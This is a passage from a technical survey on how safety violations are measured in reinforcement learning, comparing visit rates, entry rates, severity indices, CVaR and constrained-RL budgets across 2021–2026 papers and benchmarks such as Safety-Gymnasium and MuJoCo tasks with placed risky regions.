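*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where frequency and excess give different results. The paper tests neural networks that adapt to an unfamiliar task from the history of their own episodes, without changing their parameters. In two of the tasks, one with a simulated cheetah and one with a four-legged figure called Ant, running faster than a hidden limit incurs a cost, and the budget varies from test to test. One method, Safe AD, relies on the history alone. Another,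 A-Lag, also makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and strengthens this correction after an episode that goes over budget.

In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. Both had a mean excess of about 2.2, because A-Lag's overruns averaged about 12 and Safe AD's about 6. With the cheetah, A-Lag exceeded its budget more often than Safe AD (15.8% of episodes against 12.3%) but by less each time (about 13 against 20). A-Lag also had the lower mean cost with the cheetah, so mean cost alone would be misleading about which method exceeded its budget more often. These figures average over three training seeds, which is enough to show that the measures can disagree but provides little evidence about which method is safer.

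### Episodes that end early

A policy that falls early in an episode has fewer steps in which to enter the region. Suppose two policies each have a 0.1% chance of entering at every step. If the first stays upright for 1,000 steps, its chance of entering at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the second always falls after 100 steps, its chance is only about 10%, so it looks safer even though its risk per step is the same.

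The visit rate can understate the danger when the dangerous event ends the episode, as rollovers do in Stachowicz and Levine's driving simulations. A car that rolled at step 500 of every episode would have an entry rate of 100% of episodes but a visit rate of 0.2% of steps. When some episodes are short, the visit rate also depends on how the tester averages. If a 1,000-step episode has no visits and a 10-step episode has five, pooling the steps gives a visit rate of about 0.5%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%.

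A survival curve corrects for unequal exposure. At each step s, let nₛ be the number of episodes still running that have not yet entered, and dₛ the number that enter at that step. The estimated chance of staying out through step t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

If 50 of 100 episodes end in a fall at step 100 and 10 of the other 50 enter the hazard region at step 200, the raw entry rate is 10%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (1 − 10/50) = 20%. This estimate assumes that the episodes that fell would otherwise have entered as often as the rest. If the riskier episodes were the ones that fell, they would have entered more often, and 20% is too low. It is therefore safer to report falls as a separate outcome, alongside entries and episodes that finished without either.

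### Policies that do little

A policy that stands still outside the region gets a perfect score on every measure in the table. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, addresses this by splitting the success rate into safe and unsafe success rates and using the safe success rate as its main score. It warns that a policy can have a low violation rate because it rarely acts or because it fails before the dangerous part of the task. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) similarly plots the probability of reaching the goal beside the probability of entering an unsafe state.

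Ranking methods by violation rate alone can favor one that fails at the task. In Kwon and colleagues' results for a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, a method called CDT had the lowest violation rate of the three main methods, 10.8%, but never learned to find the goal.

Counting only unsafe successes has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out unsafe failures. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored robot-arm policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Of the 18 policies it tested on tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe success, at 10.8% of all episodes. But 22.6% of its episodes were unsafe, and more than half of those were failures.

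For tasks without a clear finish, a tester can divide the number of entries into the hazard region by the amount of work done, such as metres travelled. A policy that stands still then has an undefined rate, because it travels zero metres, rather than a perfect score of zero.

Another option is to divide the count by the number of opportunities for harm. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts violations per triggered event, a moment when a safety rule starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp. This accounts for the possibility that capable policies break more rules only because they do more. On one set of simulated kitchen tasks, more successful policies still tended to have more violations per event, but the correlation (0.66) covered only five policies and was not statistically significant. On a set of tabletop tasks, more successful policies had fewer violations per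 event.

Dividing violations by opportunities ignores how often a policy avoids those opportunities. If each entry into the region counts as an opportunity and each penalty as a violation, A scores 0.02 and C scores 1, although C stays out of the region in 98% of episodes. B has no opportunities, so its score is undefined. Reports therefore have to give the number of opportunities alongside the ratio.

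### Long stays and flickering boundaries

In a test of 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the visit rate is 0.5% whether one episode spends 500 consecutive steps in the region or every episode enters it five times for a single step each. The long stay may be far worse when harm builds up with time, as it does in an overheating motor. The longest dwell time distinguishes the two cases, since it is 500 steps in the first and 1 step in the second.

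The entry rates also differ, at 1% and 100%, but they make the single long stay look milder because they record only whether an episode entered the region, not how long it stayed. Automatic monitors often have the same limitation. Huang and colleagues describe one that checks whether a robot holds an object steadily until release. After one slip, the monitor stays in a failed state, so it can't register a recovery or another slip. They added a recovery condition that resets the monitor, which lets it count repeated violations and time each one. They found a pattern that a single pass-or-fail result would have hidden. As the kitchen tasks got longer, violations per event rose from about 0.03 to about 0.075, while the share of the episode spent in violation per event fell.

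Counting separate entries can overstate the number of visits, because a body that hovers on the boundary may cross it dozens of times in a second, and each crossing counts. Huang and colleagues ignore very brief changes to filter out noise from the simulator. Another remedy is to count a departure only once the body has moved some distance away from the region.

### Near misses and thin regions

A policy that passes one centimetre from a cliff in every episode has the same entry rate as one that stays a metre away. Recording the lowest signed distance to the region in each episode, positive outside and negative inside, distinguishes the two. A histogram of these values shows both near misses and deep intrusions. The distance can also be non-spatial, such as the gap between a measured force and the highest force allowed.

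Fan and colleagues use such margins to grade violations. Under a limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 and a contact of 500 both count as one violation. Their severity index divides the overshoot by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1:

severity = min(1, overshoot / (severe level − limit))

With a severe level of 400 newtons, a 201-newton contact scores 0.005, a 300-newton contact scores 0.5, and any contact of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each episode receives its worst score, and the index is the average over all episodes. OpenVLA-7B had the fewest unsafe successes but the third-worst severity. The index doesn't capture near misses, since contacts of 20 and 199 newtons both score 0, or differences above the severe level, since 500 and 5,000 newtons both score 1. The original margin is needed to measure either.

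A simulator checks the body's position only at intervals, so the body can cross a thin region between checks without being detected. In the standard cheetah task, the policy acts every 0.05 seconds, and at 5 metres per second the body covers 0.25 metres between actions. If the region is 0.1 metres thick, checking at every action detects only about 40% of crossings. This makes the entry rate too low, but the visit rate is still right on average because each detected crossing counts as 0.05 seconds when it really lasted 0.02. Checking at each of the simulator's internal frames, which are 0.01 seconds apart in this task, would detect every crossing at that speed. A tester without access to the frames can check whether the line between two successive positions passes through the region.

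A related error arises when the time between decisions varies, as it can in the cheetah and other tasks that *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted. The share of steps in the region is then not the same as the share of time there, so each step has to be weighted by its duration.

### Deterministic and sampled actions

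Many algorithms train a stochastic policy and then test a deterministic version that always takes the average action. The two versions can produce very different visit counts. Suppose a car's average actions hold it at 9.5 metres per second, under a limit of 10, and sampling actions makes the speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. The deterministic version never breaks the limit. With sampling, each independent reading has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it, and the chance of at least one violation in 100 readings is about 90%.

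Switching off a policy's randomness by always taking its average action can also create danger. If the policy steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, its average action goes straight into the obstacle. Researchers who publish a count should report whether the randomness was on or off.

### Where the boundary lies

If a tester draws the hazard region wide enough to include policy B's detour, B's entry rate rises from 0% to 100%, although B still earns 85 in every episode and never incurs a penalty. The boundary also determines what the violation rate measures. In Wang and colleagues' cheetah task, a violation occurs whenever the body is less than 9 units from a wall, so the rate measures closeness. In their tasks with moving particles, the penalty applies when bodies overlap, so the same formula measures collisions.

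Fan and colleagues take their limits from safety standards, hardware limits and earlier benchmarks rather than from the behavior of the policies under test. This prevents a tester from choosing, even unintentionally, a limit that favors one policy. They also apply a limit only where the task allows the robot to respect it. For example, tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees normally counts as a violation, but not when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack. This avoids false alarms but misses some violations, because a rule that conflicts with one part of a task is switched off for the whole episode. Any single limit is partly arbitrary, so it helps to recount the same episodes under several limits.

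### When nobody knows the costly states beforehand

The tester knows where the hazard is, but the policy may not have that information. In two navigation tasks that Kwon and colleagues used, the agent can't sense a hazard until it touches one, so an early entry may be the only way to locate it. Repeat entries are then more informative than total entries. In all five of their environments, A-Lag's violation rate dropped after the first episode. An average over all test episodes therefore depends on how many there were, and a curve of the rate by episode number is easier to interpret.

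Counting visits is harder when the tester doesn't know where the hazard region is. One approach is to define the region by physical effects, such as excessive force or torque, which a tester can measure without knowing where they will occur. Another is to save a complete recording of every episode, so that someone can apply a new definition later. Fan and colleagues score recorded episodes this way, without rerunning the policies.

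A tester can also define the region by finding what the states before the worst returns had in common. The tester should then count visits in new episodes, because a boundary drawn around the accidents in one set of episodes will fit those accidents too closely and may miss others. If no bad episode has occurred, this method can't be used, and a count of zero visits to a guessed region is little evidence about dangers outside it. Unfamiliar states, such as those on which several predictive networks disagree, can serve as a provisional region, though it may include safe states and miss dangerous ones that are familiar.

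### What 2026 papers mean by "violation rate"

Papers published in 2026 use "violation rate", or a similar name, for quantities with different denominators. Wang and colleagues run 100 held-out test episodes and report the share with a positive penalty at any step. Kwon and colleagues report the share of test episodes that go over budget. *SafeMind* (2026), which studies four-legged robots, reports the share of time steps at which any of several safety functions is negative.

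Other papers count during training. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that contain at least one forbidden action, and Zhang and colleagues report the share of training episodes over the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) instead averages the cost over each training epoch, which is a batch of episodes, and reports the share of epochs above the limit after the first 30% of training. It also reports how many epochs pass before the average is back under the limit.

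The last two columns of the table apply each definition to policies A and C, as if neither changed during training. As before, each step in the region adds one unit of cost and the budget is 5. Being in the region counts as a violation, except in the row for Huang and colleagues, where each entry into the region counts as an event and each penalty counts as a violation.

| Source | What it counts | Divided by | Phase | A | C |
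|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | episodes with any penalty | episodes | test | 100% | 2% |
| Kwon and colleagues | episodes over budget | episodes | test | 100% | 2% |
| *SafeStage* | episodes that break the safety condition | episodes | test | 100% | 2% |
| *SafeMind* | unsafe steps | time steps | test | 20% | 0.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | violations | triggered events | test | 2% | 100% |
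| *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | episodes with any forbidden action | episodes | training | 100% | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | episodes over budget | episodes | training | 100% | 2% |
| *CSPO* | epochs with average cost over the limit | epochs | training | 100% | about 0% |

A "violation rate" of 2% can therefore describe either policy. Rates from training, like the rollover counts for the learning car, also include policies that training later replaced. *CAPSULE* (2026) instead runs 10 evaluation episodes after every training update, which measures each version of the policy separately. A total over all these episodes still doesn't measure the final policy.

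Another problem with a rate per epoch is that it depends on how many episodes each epoch contains. Suppose the cost is the penalty itself, which is 500 and occurs in 2% of episodes, and the limit on an epoch's average cost per episode is 20. With 20 episodes per epoch, a single penalty raises the average to at least 25, so about 33% of epochs are violations. With 1,000 episodes per epoch, the average stays close to 10 and almost no epochs are violations, although the policy and its 2% accident rate are the same.

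## What have tests with a deliberately placed risky region found?

Comparing how often two algorithms enter a hazard region requires a task in which one should enter it and the other should stay out. The standard MuJoCo tasks offer no such choice, so experimenters change the reward in one part of the state space and work out beforehand what a cautious policy would do. They then train risk-averse and risk-neutral algorithms on the altered task and compare their returns and visits to the region. Some experimenters attach random penalties to speed or posture, which lowers the average reward in the region and also makes it uncertain. Others add random noise to the reward at certain positions without changing its average.

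### A speed limit for a toy car

The toy car problem of Armengol Urpí and colleagues can be solved by hand. The car moves along a line, and each action changes its speed by at most 0.1. At full acceleration it covers the 2.5 units to the goal in 23 moves, which the results list as 24 steps, 13 of them above the speed limit of 1. A car that accelerates to the limit and stays there needs 30 moves, or 31 steps counted the same way.

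The fast policy averages 370 − 240 − 65 = 65 points, after losing 240 for its 24 steps and an average of 65 in fines. The best careful policy always scores 60. In the worst tenth of episodes, the fast policy averages about 5.4 fines and a score of −4. A risk-neutral algorithm should therefore choose the fast policy, and an algorithm that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1 should choose the careful one. The careful policy has the higher CVaR at any α below about 0.9, so even a slightly risk-averse algorithm should choose it.

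Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained three algorithms with five seeds each. D4PG is risk-neutral, while RAAC (risk-averse actor-critic) and WCPG (worst cases policy gradient) are designed to maximize CVaR at 0.1.

| Algorithm | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |
| WCPG | 79.8 | 15.8 | 13 | 24 |
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |

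The measured returns are higher than the calculated ones, but D4PG and RAAC behaved as predicted. RAAC took two more steps than the best careful policy, which lowered its return by 20 points. By the same calculation, avoiding the fines lowers mean return by only about 5 points, so most of RAAC's shortfall came from driving more slowly than the limit required.

WCPG had the same risk-averse objective as RAAC but, contrary to prediction, did not learn a risk-averse policy, even though the task had only one dimension. It treats returns as normally distributed, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues argue that this made it underestimate the spread of the fast policy's returns. The assumption of normality is not enough to explain the failure, because a normal distribution with the fast policy's calculated mean of 65 and standard deviation of 36 has a CVaR of about 2, which is close to the true −4 and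 far below 60. More likely, WCPG estimated the spread wrongly or never found the careful policy.

The tests were small. Armengol Urpí and colleagues ran each final policy for 1,000 interactions. If an interaction is one time step, the fast policy completed about 42 episodes, so the worst tenth of them was about four episodes.

### Penalties for three simulated bodies

The same paper applies random penalties to three MuJoCo bodies: the cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Here, the algorithms learned offline, from fixed recordings rather than their own attempts. Each body had a "medium" and an "expert" set of recordings, named for the skill of the policy that produced them.

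| Task | Where penalties occur | Penalty | Probability per step | Average cost per step | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | speed above 1 | 25 | 0.2 | 5 | 400 steps |
| HalfCheetah, medium | speed above 4 | 70 | 0.1 | 7 | 200 steps |
| HalfCheetah, expert | speed above 10 | 70 | 0.1 | 7 | 200 steps |
| Walker | pitch angle beyond 0.5 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 500 steps |
| Hopper | pitch angle beyond 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 500 steps |

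The walker and the hopper fall if they lean to twice the threshold angle, and a fall ends the episode. Their penalties therefore also signal that a fall is close.

O-RAAC, the offline version of RAAC, imitates the recorded actions and then adjusts them to raise CVaR at 0.1. It was mainly compared with two risk-neutral algorithms: O-D4PG, which has a similar design but maximizes the mean, and BEAR, an established offline algorithm. Armengol Urpí and colleagues evaluated policies on 20 episodes at intervals during training, kept the one with the best CVaR, and tested it on 100 episodes with each of five seeds. Retesting matters because CVaR at 0.1 from 20 episodes averages only the two worst, so the selected policy may have scored best by luck.

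| Recordings | O-RAAC CVaR | O-RAAC mean | O-D4PG CVaR | O-D4PG mean | BEAR CVaR | BEAR mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 | 331 | 66 | 341 | 15 | 312 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 | 1,180 | 556 | 1,010 | 44 | 557 |
| Walker, medium | 751 | 1,282 | 31 | 308 | 517 | 1,318 |
| Walker, expert | 1,172 | 2,006 | 773 | 1,870 | 1,017 | 1,783 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 | 1,482 | 1,008 | 1,098 | 1,252 | 1,575 |
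| Hopper, expert | 980 | 1,385 | 606 | 783 | 852 | 1,180 |

O-RAAC had a higher CVaR than both risk-neutral algorithms on all six sets of recordings. The contrast was clearest on the medium cheetah set, where O-RAAC and O-D4PG had almost the same mean but very different tails. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also plotted the policies' speeds and angles. O-RAAC had moved towards the safe range, while O-D4PG mostly stayed close to the recorded behaviour, much of which was in the penalized range.

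These results don't isolate risk aversion as well as the car does. O-RAAC also had the higher mean on all three expert sets, so it didn't trade mean reward for safety, and the risk-neutral algorithms had failed to maximize the mean. The cheetah's reward explains part of this. It includes the forward speed, so exceeding the limit by 1 metre per second earns at most about one extra point per step but loses an average of 7. A perfect risk-neutral policy would therefore obey the limit too, unless it could run more than 7 metres per second over it.

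O-D4PG moved into the safe range with the expert cheetah recordings. Its CVaR of 556 was 39 points below O-RAAC's, a gap much smaller than the standard deviations across runs (263 for O-D4PG and 191 for O-RAAC). Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute the change to the low average return of the recorded behaviour under the new penalties. When the risky region lowers the average return, a risk-neutral algorithm can also learn to avoid it.

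In the hopper tasks, O-RAAC earned a higher return than O-D4PG mainly because it kept the body upright longer. On the medium recordings, O-D4PG earned about 3.06 points per step and lasted 359 steps, while O-RAAC earned about 2.97 and lasted 499, and the expert recordings show the same pattern. O-RAAC may have fallen less often because it learned to avoid the penalized angles, but its higher return reflects better balance as well as fewer penalties. The paper's claim that O-RAAC's episodes lasted longest is wrong for the walker, where BEAR's lasted longer on both sets of recordings (468 steps against 397, and 463 against 432).

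Changing α gave mixed results. With the cheetah, O-RAAC trained on the worst quarter of outcomes averaged higher over the worst tenth than O-RAAC trained on the worst tenth itself, by 252 to 214 on the medium recordings and 695 to 595 on the expert ones. With the walker and the hopper, the version trained on the worst tenth did better. A higher CVaR in one task is therefore weak evidence that the chosen α produced the difference.

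### Noisy zones

In their 2023 study of the Gini deviation, Luo and colleagues defined the risky region by position along the x-axis. At every step inside it, they added a standard normal random number, multiplied by 10, to the reward.

Luo and colleagues used three tasks: InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole and earns one point per step; HalfCheetah, the running figure; and Swimmer, a chain of three segments that propels itself with two motors. Besides changing the reward noise, they added the missing position to the observations in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and rewarded speed in either direction so that both bodies could move away from the zone. They also reduced the pendulum's random starting speed from ±0.01 to ±0.0005, because a faster start could push the cart into the zone before the policy could prevent it.

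In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) replaced the swimmer with Ant, a four-legged figure, and changed the zones. Luo and colleagues changed the zones again in 2025 to compare nine measures of variability.

| Year | Task | Noisy zone | Noise multiplier | Longest episode | Measure of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
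| 2023 | InvertedPendulum | X above 0.01 | 10 | 500 steps | share of steps in the zone |
| 2023 | HalfCheetah | X below −3 | 10 | 500 steps | share of steps in the zone |
| 2023 | Swimmer | X above 0.5 | 10 | 500 steps | share of steps in the zone |
| 2024 | InvertedPendulum | X above 0.04 | 10 | 300 steps | share of steps outside the zone |
| 2024 | HalfCheetah and Ant | X below −3 | 50 | 500 steps | final X-position |
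| 2025 | InvertedPendulum | X above 0.01 | 10 | 300 steps | share of steps outside the zone |
| 2025 | HalfCheetah | X below −0.5 | 50 | 500 steps | share of steps outside the zone |

All three papers plot their MuJoCo results as learning curves averaged over ten seeds and don't tabulate final values, so the results support rankings better than exact comparisons. Each evaluation in the 2023 curves used 20 test episodes. The method that penalized the Gini deviation had higher returns and lower visit rates to the risky zone than three methods that penalized the variance of the return. MVPI, which penalizes the variance of single-step rewards, also learned to avoid the zone in all three tasks.

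Luo and colleagues then designed two tasks in which avoiding the noise at the start would be a mistake. For positive X, they multiplied the noise by 10 × (1 − X/20), so it weakened as the cheetah or swimmer moved forward, and they rewarded only forward speed. The body had to cross the noisiest stretch to reach quieter ground. Only the Gini method showed a clear tendency to move forward, while MVPI, which had avoided the fixed zones, failed. A low visit rate in the earlier tasks was therefore not enough to show that a method could weigh present noise against a better outcome later. (The formula reaches zero at X = 20 and grows in size again beyond it, so the intended behaviour holds only up to that distance unless the program caps it.)

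Luo and colleagues compared an ordinary CVaR policy gradient, which learns only from the worst returns in each batch, with a mixture policy, which combines risk-neutral and risk-averse behaviour. They set α to 0.2. Both methods learned to balance the pendulum outside the noisy zone. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the ordinary method always finished near the starting point. It would have recorded no visits to a zone three units away, even though it had learned almost nothing. The mixture policy travelled away from the zone. Two methods based on distributional critics generally did poorly in all three tasks.

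In the 2025 comparison, Luo and colleagues left variance and semi-variance out of the plots for the MuJoCo avoidance tasks because policies trained with them never learned the tasks properly. With the cheetah, policies trained with any of the other seven measures earned higher returns and spent more time outside the zone than those trained with PPO, a risk-neutral algorithm. Training with the inter-quantile range, the distance between a high and a low quantile, kept the cheetah out of the zone most. With the pendulum, penalizing the average distance from the median raised the return quickly but didn't produce a clearly risk-averse policy.

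The same paper gives approximate figures for a lunar lander, which has four discrete actions. Landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. Policies trained with four of the measures, including the Gini deviation, landed on the left in more than 80% of episodes. Those trained with two other measures, the standard deviation and the distance from the median, stayed below 60%, not far from the 50% expected of a policy with no preference.

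Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work with other algorithms. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* also uses zero-mean noise, and policies that wandered near the start scored highly, which is another reason to measure distance travelled. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, which optimizes entropic risk, concludes that its algorithm reliably learns risk-sensitive policies with high returns in its altered MuJoCo tasks. The algorithm is risk-averse when a parameter β in its objective is negative and risk-seeking when β is positive. Changing only the sign of β is therefore a useful check, because it should move the policy out of a noisy zone or into it.

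### How much a noisy zone penalizes a policy

If the rest of an episode is predictable and each step in a zone adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the return after k steps in the zone has a standard deviation of σ√k. The return is then normally distributed, and its CVaR at 0.1 is 1.755σ√k below its mean. With σ = 10, this gap is 17.5 points after one step, 175 after 100 and 392 after 500. The hundredth step adds less than one point. Training on CVaR therefore strongly discourages a policy from entering the zone, but only weakly discourages it from staying once it has already spent a long time there.

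Entropic risk with strength b lowers the score by bσ²/2 for each step in the zone, or 50b when σ is 10, so leaving one step earlier always reduces the penalty by the same amount. Two risk-averse policies can therefore visit the zone at different rates because their risk measures penalize long stays differently, even if both algorithms work perfectly.

The size of the noise and the length of the episode also change the score. If a cheetah runs into the zone and stays there for 488 of its 500 steps, its CVaR at 0.1 is about 388 points below its mean with the 2023 noise and about 1,938 points below with the 2025 noise. A pendulum that balances inside the zone throughout has a CVaR of about 108 in a 500-step episode and about −4 in a 300-step one. CVaRs from different papers are therefore not comparable, even if the papers all call the task InvertedPendulum.

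### What these designs leave out

In the two-way cheetah tasks, a policy can avoid the noise without giving up any return if running right is as easy as running left. Even a slight preference for predictable returns then makes running right the better choice. These tasks can therefore show whether a policy avoids noise when it loses no return by doing so, but not how much return it would give up to avoid it. In the car task, avoidance does reduce the return, but only by about 5 points.

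A risk-neutral policy can also avoid the zone by luck, because it is free to run in either direction. If each training run is equally likely to learn to run left or right, all ten seeds will run right in about one in 1,000 experiments, and at least eight will do so in about 5% of experiments. An average visit rate of 20% could come from two policies that spend almost the whole episode in the zone and eight that never enter it, or from ten policies that all make short visits. Reporting results for each seed, rather than only an averaged curve, would show which occurred.

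The reward adds further ambiguity. The 2023 cheetah task rewards speed in either direction, so a cheetah that runs back and forth near the start can earn almost as much as one that runs steadily away. In the mixture-policy experiments, Luo and colleagues instead rewarded an increase in distance from the starting point, so running back and forth gains nothing overall. But a cheetah then earns the same expected return on either side, so they reported its final position to show risk aversion instead of relying on returns.

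Most of the placed regions don't contain rare events either. A cheetah that runs left at 5 units per second reaches X = −3 after 12 steps, then spends the remaining 488 in the noisy region. In the speed task, a cheetah that exceeds the limit for 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of at least one penalty. One that exceeds it for all 200 steps receives about 20 penalties, worth 1,400 points in total, and the worst tenth of such episodes is only about 520 points below the average. Armengol Urpí and colleagues describe the penalty as a model of a rare catastrophe in which the robot breaks, but the simulated robot keeps running after each penalty.

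These tasks mainly test for policies like the invented policy A, which deliberately takes a risky route. They provide much less evidence about policy C, which normally stays out of the risky region but occasionally loses control, because neither the noise nor the fines affects the body's movement. The walker and the hopper come closer to testing for C, since leaning too far makes them fall. Reward noise also provides no separate measure of harm, unlike the costs recorded in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

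The shape of the noise also matters. Normal noise produces good surprises as often as bad ones, and extreme values are very rare. In a maze with discrete moves, Luo and colleagues also tried uniform noise, skewed Pareto noise and a distribution with artificial outliers. The algorithm using the inter-quantile range, which did well with the cheetah, learned more slowly when the outliers lay beyond the quantiles it measures. An algorithm that avoids normal noise may therefore still fail to avoid a rare disaster.

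The choice of tasks may also favour success. Luo and colleagues left out other MuJoCo tasks because risk-neutral learning failed once they added similar noise. This was reasonable, since a risk-averse algorithm's failure on those tasks would have been hard to interpret. But the published results therefore cover tasks that remain learnable with noisy rewards, and we can infer little from them about how often risk-averse training would succeed elsewhere. The 2024 experiments excluded tasks because moving backward was harder than moving forward. In 2025, Luo and colleagues described constructing reproducible tasks with meaningful risk trade-offs as a complex research problem in its own right.

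The cheetah needs its position in the observation to respond to the boundary, but this makes the zone easy to identify, because the policy only has to learn one threshold on one coordinate. Avoiding the zone doesn't show that the policy would recognize a dangerous slope or a slippery floor from its usual observations. The speed and posture tasks don't have this problem, because the policy already observes its speed and body angle.

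### What a fair test requires

A placed region is a fair test of avoidance if it meets several conditions, most of which a tester can check before training the risk-averse policy:

- The policy with the best mean enters the region, and the policy with the best tail stays out. The tester should calculate or estimate both scores, including the mean return that avoidance costs.
- Both routes are learnable. One way to check is to train a risk-neutral algorithm with the region closed off, then train it again with the region open but the penalty removed.
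- The policy can sense the boundary and has time to respond. Starting states must not carry the body into the region regardless of its actions.
- A policy that stands still or falls early gets a visibly poor score. Return alone may not show this, so the results should include progress through the task.
- The comparison changes only the attitude to risk. Using one algorithm with α set to 1 and then to 0.1 is better than comparing two algorithms that also differ in learning speed, because avoidance can have causes other than risk aversion.
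- If the claim is about rare harm, the harm has to be rare per episode and not just per step. The noise or penalty should also produce the kind of tail that the tester cares about.
- The report gives the size of the penalty relative to ordinary returns, the visit rate for each seed, and results from episodes that played no part in choosing the policy.

A small change to the car task would meet the condition on rarity and widen the gap between the two objectives. Instead of a possible fine on every step, the car would face a single 2% chance of losing 2,500 points in any episode in which it exceeds the limit. The fast policy would then have a mean of 130 − 50 = 80 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 130 − 500 = −370, while the best careful policy would still earn 60 every time. A risk-neutral algorithm should therefore choose the fast policy and a risk-averse one the careful policy. Because 98% of the fast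 policy's episodes would end without a fine, counting steps above the limit would reveal the danger sooner than the returns would, as with policy A.

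## Can a policy be safe on average and unsafe in its worst episodes?

Unlike the experiments with placed regions, constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and sets a budget d for the average episode's cost:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the mean return of policy π and J_C is its mean cost per episode. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction α of episodes can account for at most all of the cost. A policy within the budget d can therefore have a CVaR, the mean cost of those worst episodes, as high as d/α. With a budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average a cost of 250.

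### How training enforces an average

Many algorithms combine return and cost into one score, J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), in which the Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price per unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, measures the mean cost and then adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. If episodes average a cost of 35 against a budget of 25, λ rises by 10η. If they average less than 25, it falls.

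This adjustment depends only on the mean cost. The policy from the earlier example, with a cost of 500 in one episode out of fifty, has the same mean cost as a policy that costs exactly 10 every time. Both means are 15 below the budget, so λ falls by the same amount for each policy, and if their returns are equal, they get the same score. But the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 100 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

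The multiplier doesn't guarantee that the policy complies on average either. Zhang and colleagues point out that λ accumulates past violations, so it responds late to changes in the policy and tends to overshoot and oscillate. Training may therefore stop while the policy is over budget.

A policy can also meet a cost budget on average while exceeding it in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step task where moving earns 1 point and costs 1 unit, and staying still does neither. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, but it exceeds the budget in 0.9² = 81% of episodes. Each overrun is only 0.05, so the example shows frequent violations but not severe ones.

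### The Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Most of the published evidence comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks that return a cost alongside the reward at every step. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built it on Gymnasium and MuJoCo as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym.

In the velocity tasks, bodies such as the cheetah and the ant earn more reward by moving faster, but each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the episode's cost. Full-length episodes have 1,000 steps, so their mean cost is 1,000 times the visit rate, which is the fraction of steps above the limit. The usual budget of 25 therefore allows a visit rate of 2.5%.

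In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. It incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, and in some tasks when it hits an object or presses the wrong button. PointGoal1, the task that appears most often below, uses a simple robot with separate controls for turning and driving. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the task has eight hazards. The robot senses nearby objects through simulated lidar, which measures distances in different directions. The layout changes from episode to episode, so some episodes can be harder than others.

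Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments, but reported only mean return and mean cost. They state that every constrained algorithm met the budget on the velocity tasks, although one algorithm controlling a humanoid had a mean cost of about 60 in their results. The algorithms differed more in navigation, where more of the task is random.

### Early evidence of a hidden tail

In 2021, Yang and colleagues measured the tail of the cost distribution on a navigation task with a fixed goal and hazards, a random starting state and a cost budget of 15. They trained each algorithm with three seeds and ran 100 test episodes per seed. Their own algorithm, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), fits a normal distribution to future cost and applies the budget to that distribution's CVaR instead of its mean. SAC-Lagrangian uses the multiplier to constrain the mean, and CPO (constrained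 policy optimization) restricts each policy update so that the mean should stay within budget.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

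SAC-Lagrangian met the budget on average, but the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes was two and a half times that of SAC, which had no constraint. Its CVaR at 0.1 was close to 143, the highest value possible with a mean of 14.3, so almost all of its cost came from the worst 30 of its 300 test episodes. Five episodes in which the robot stayed in a hazard for about 850 steps each would be enough to produce that CVaR.

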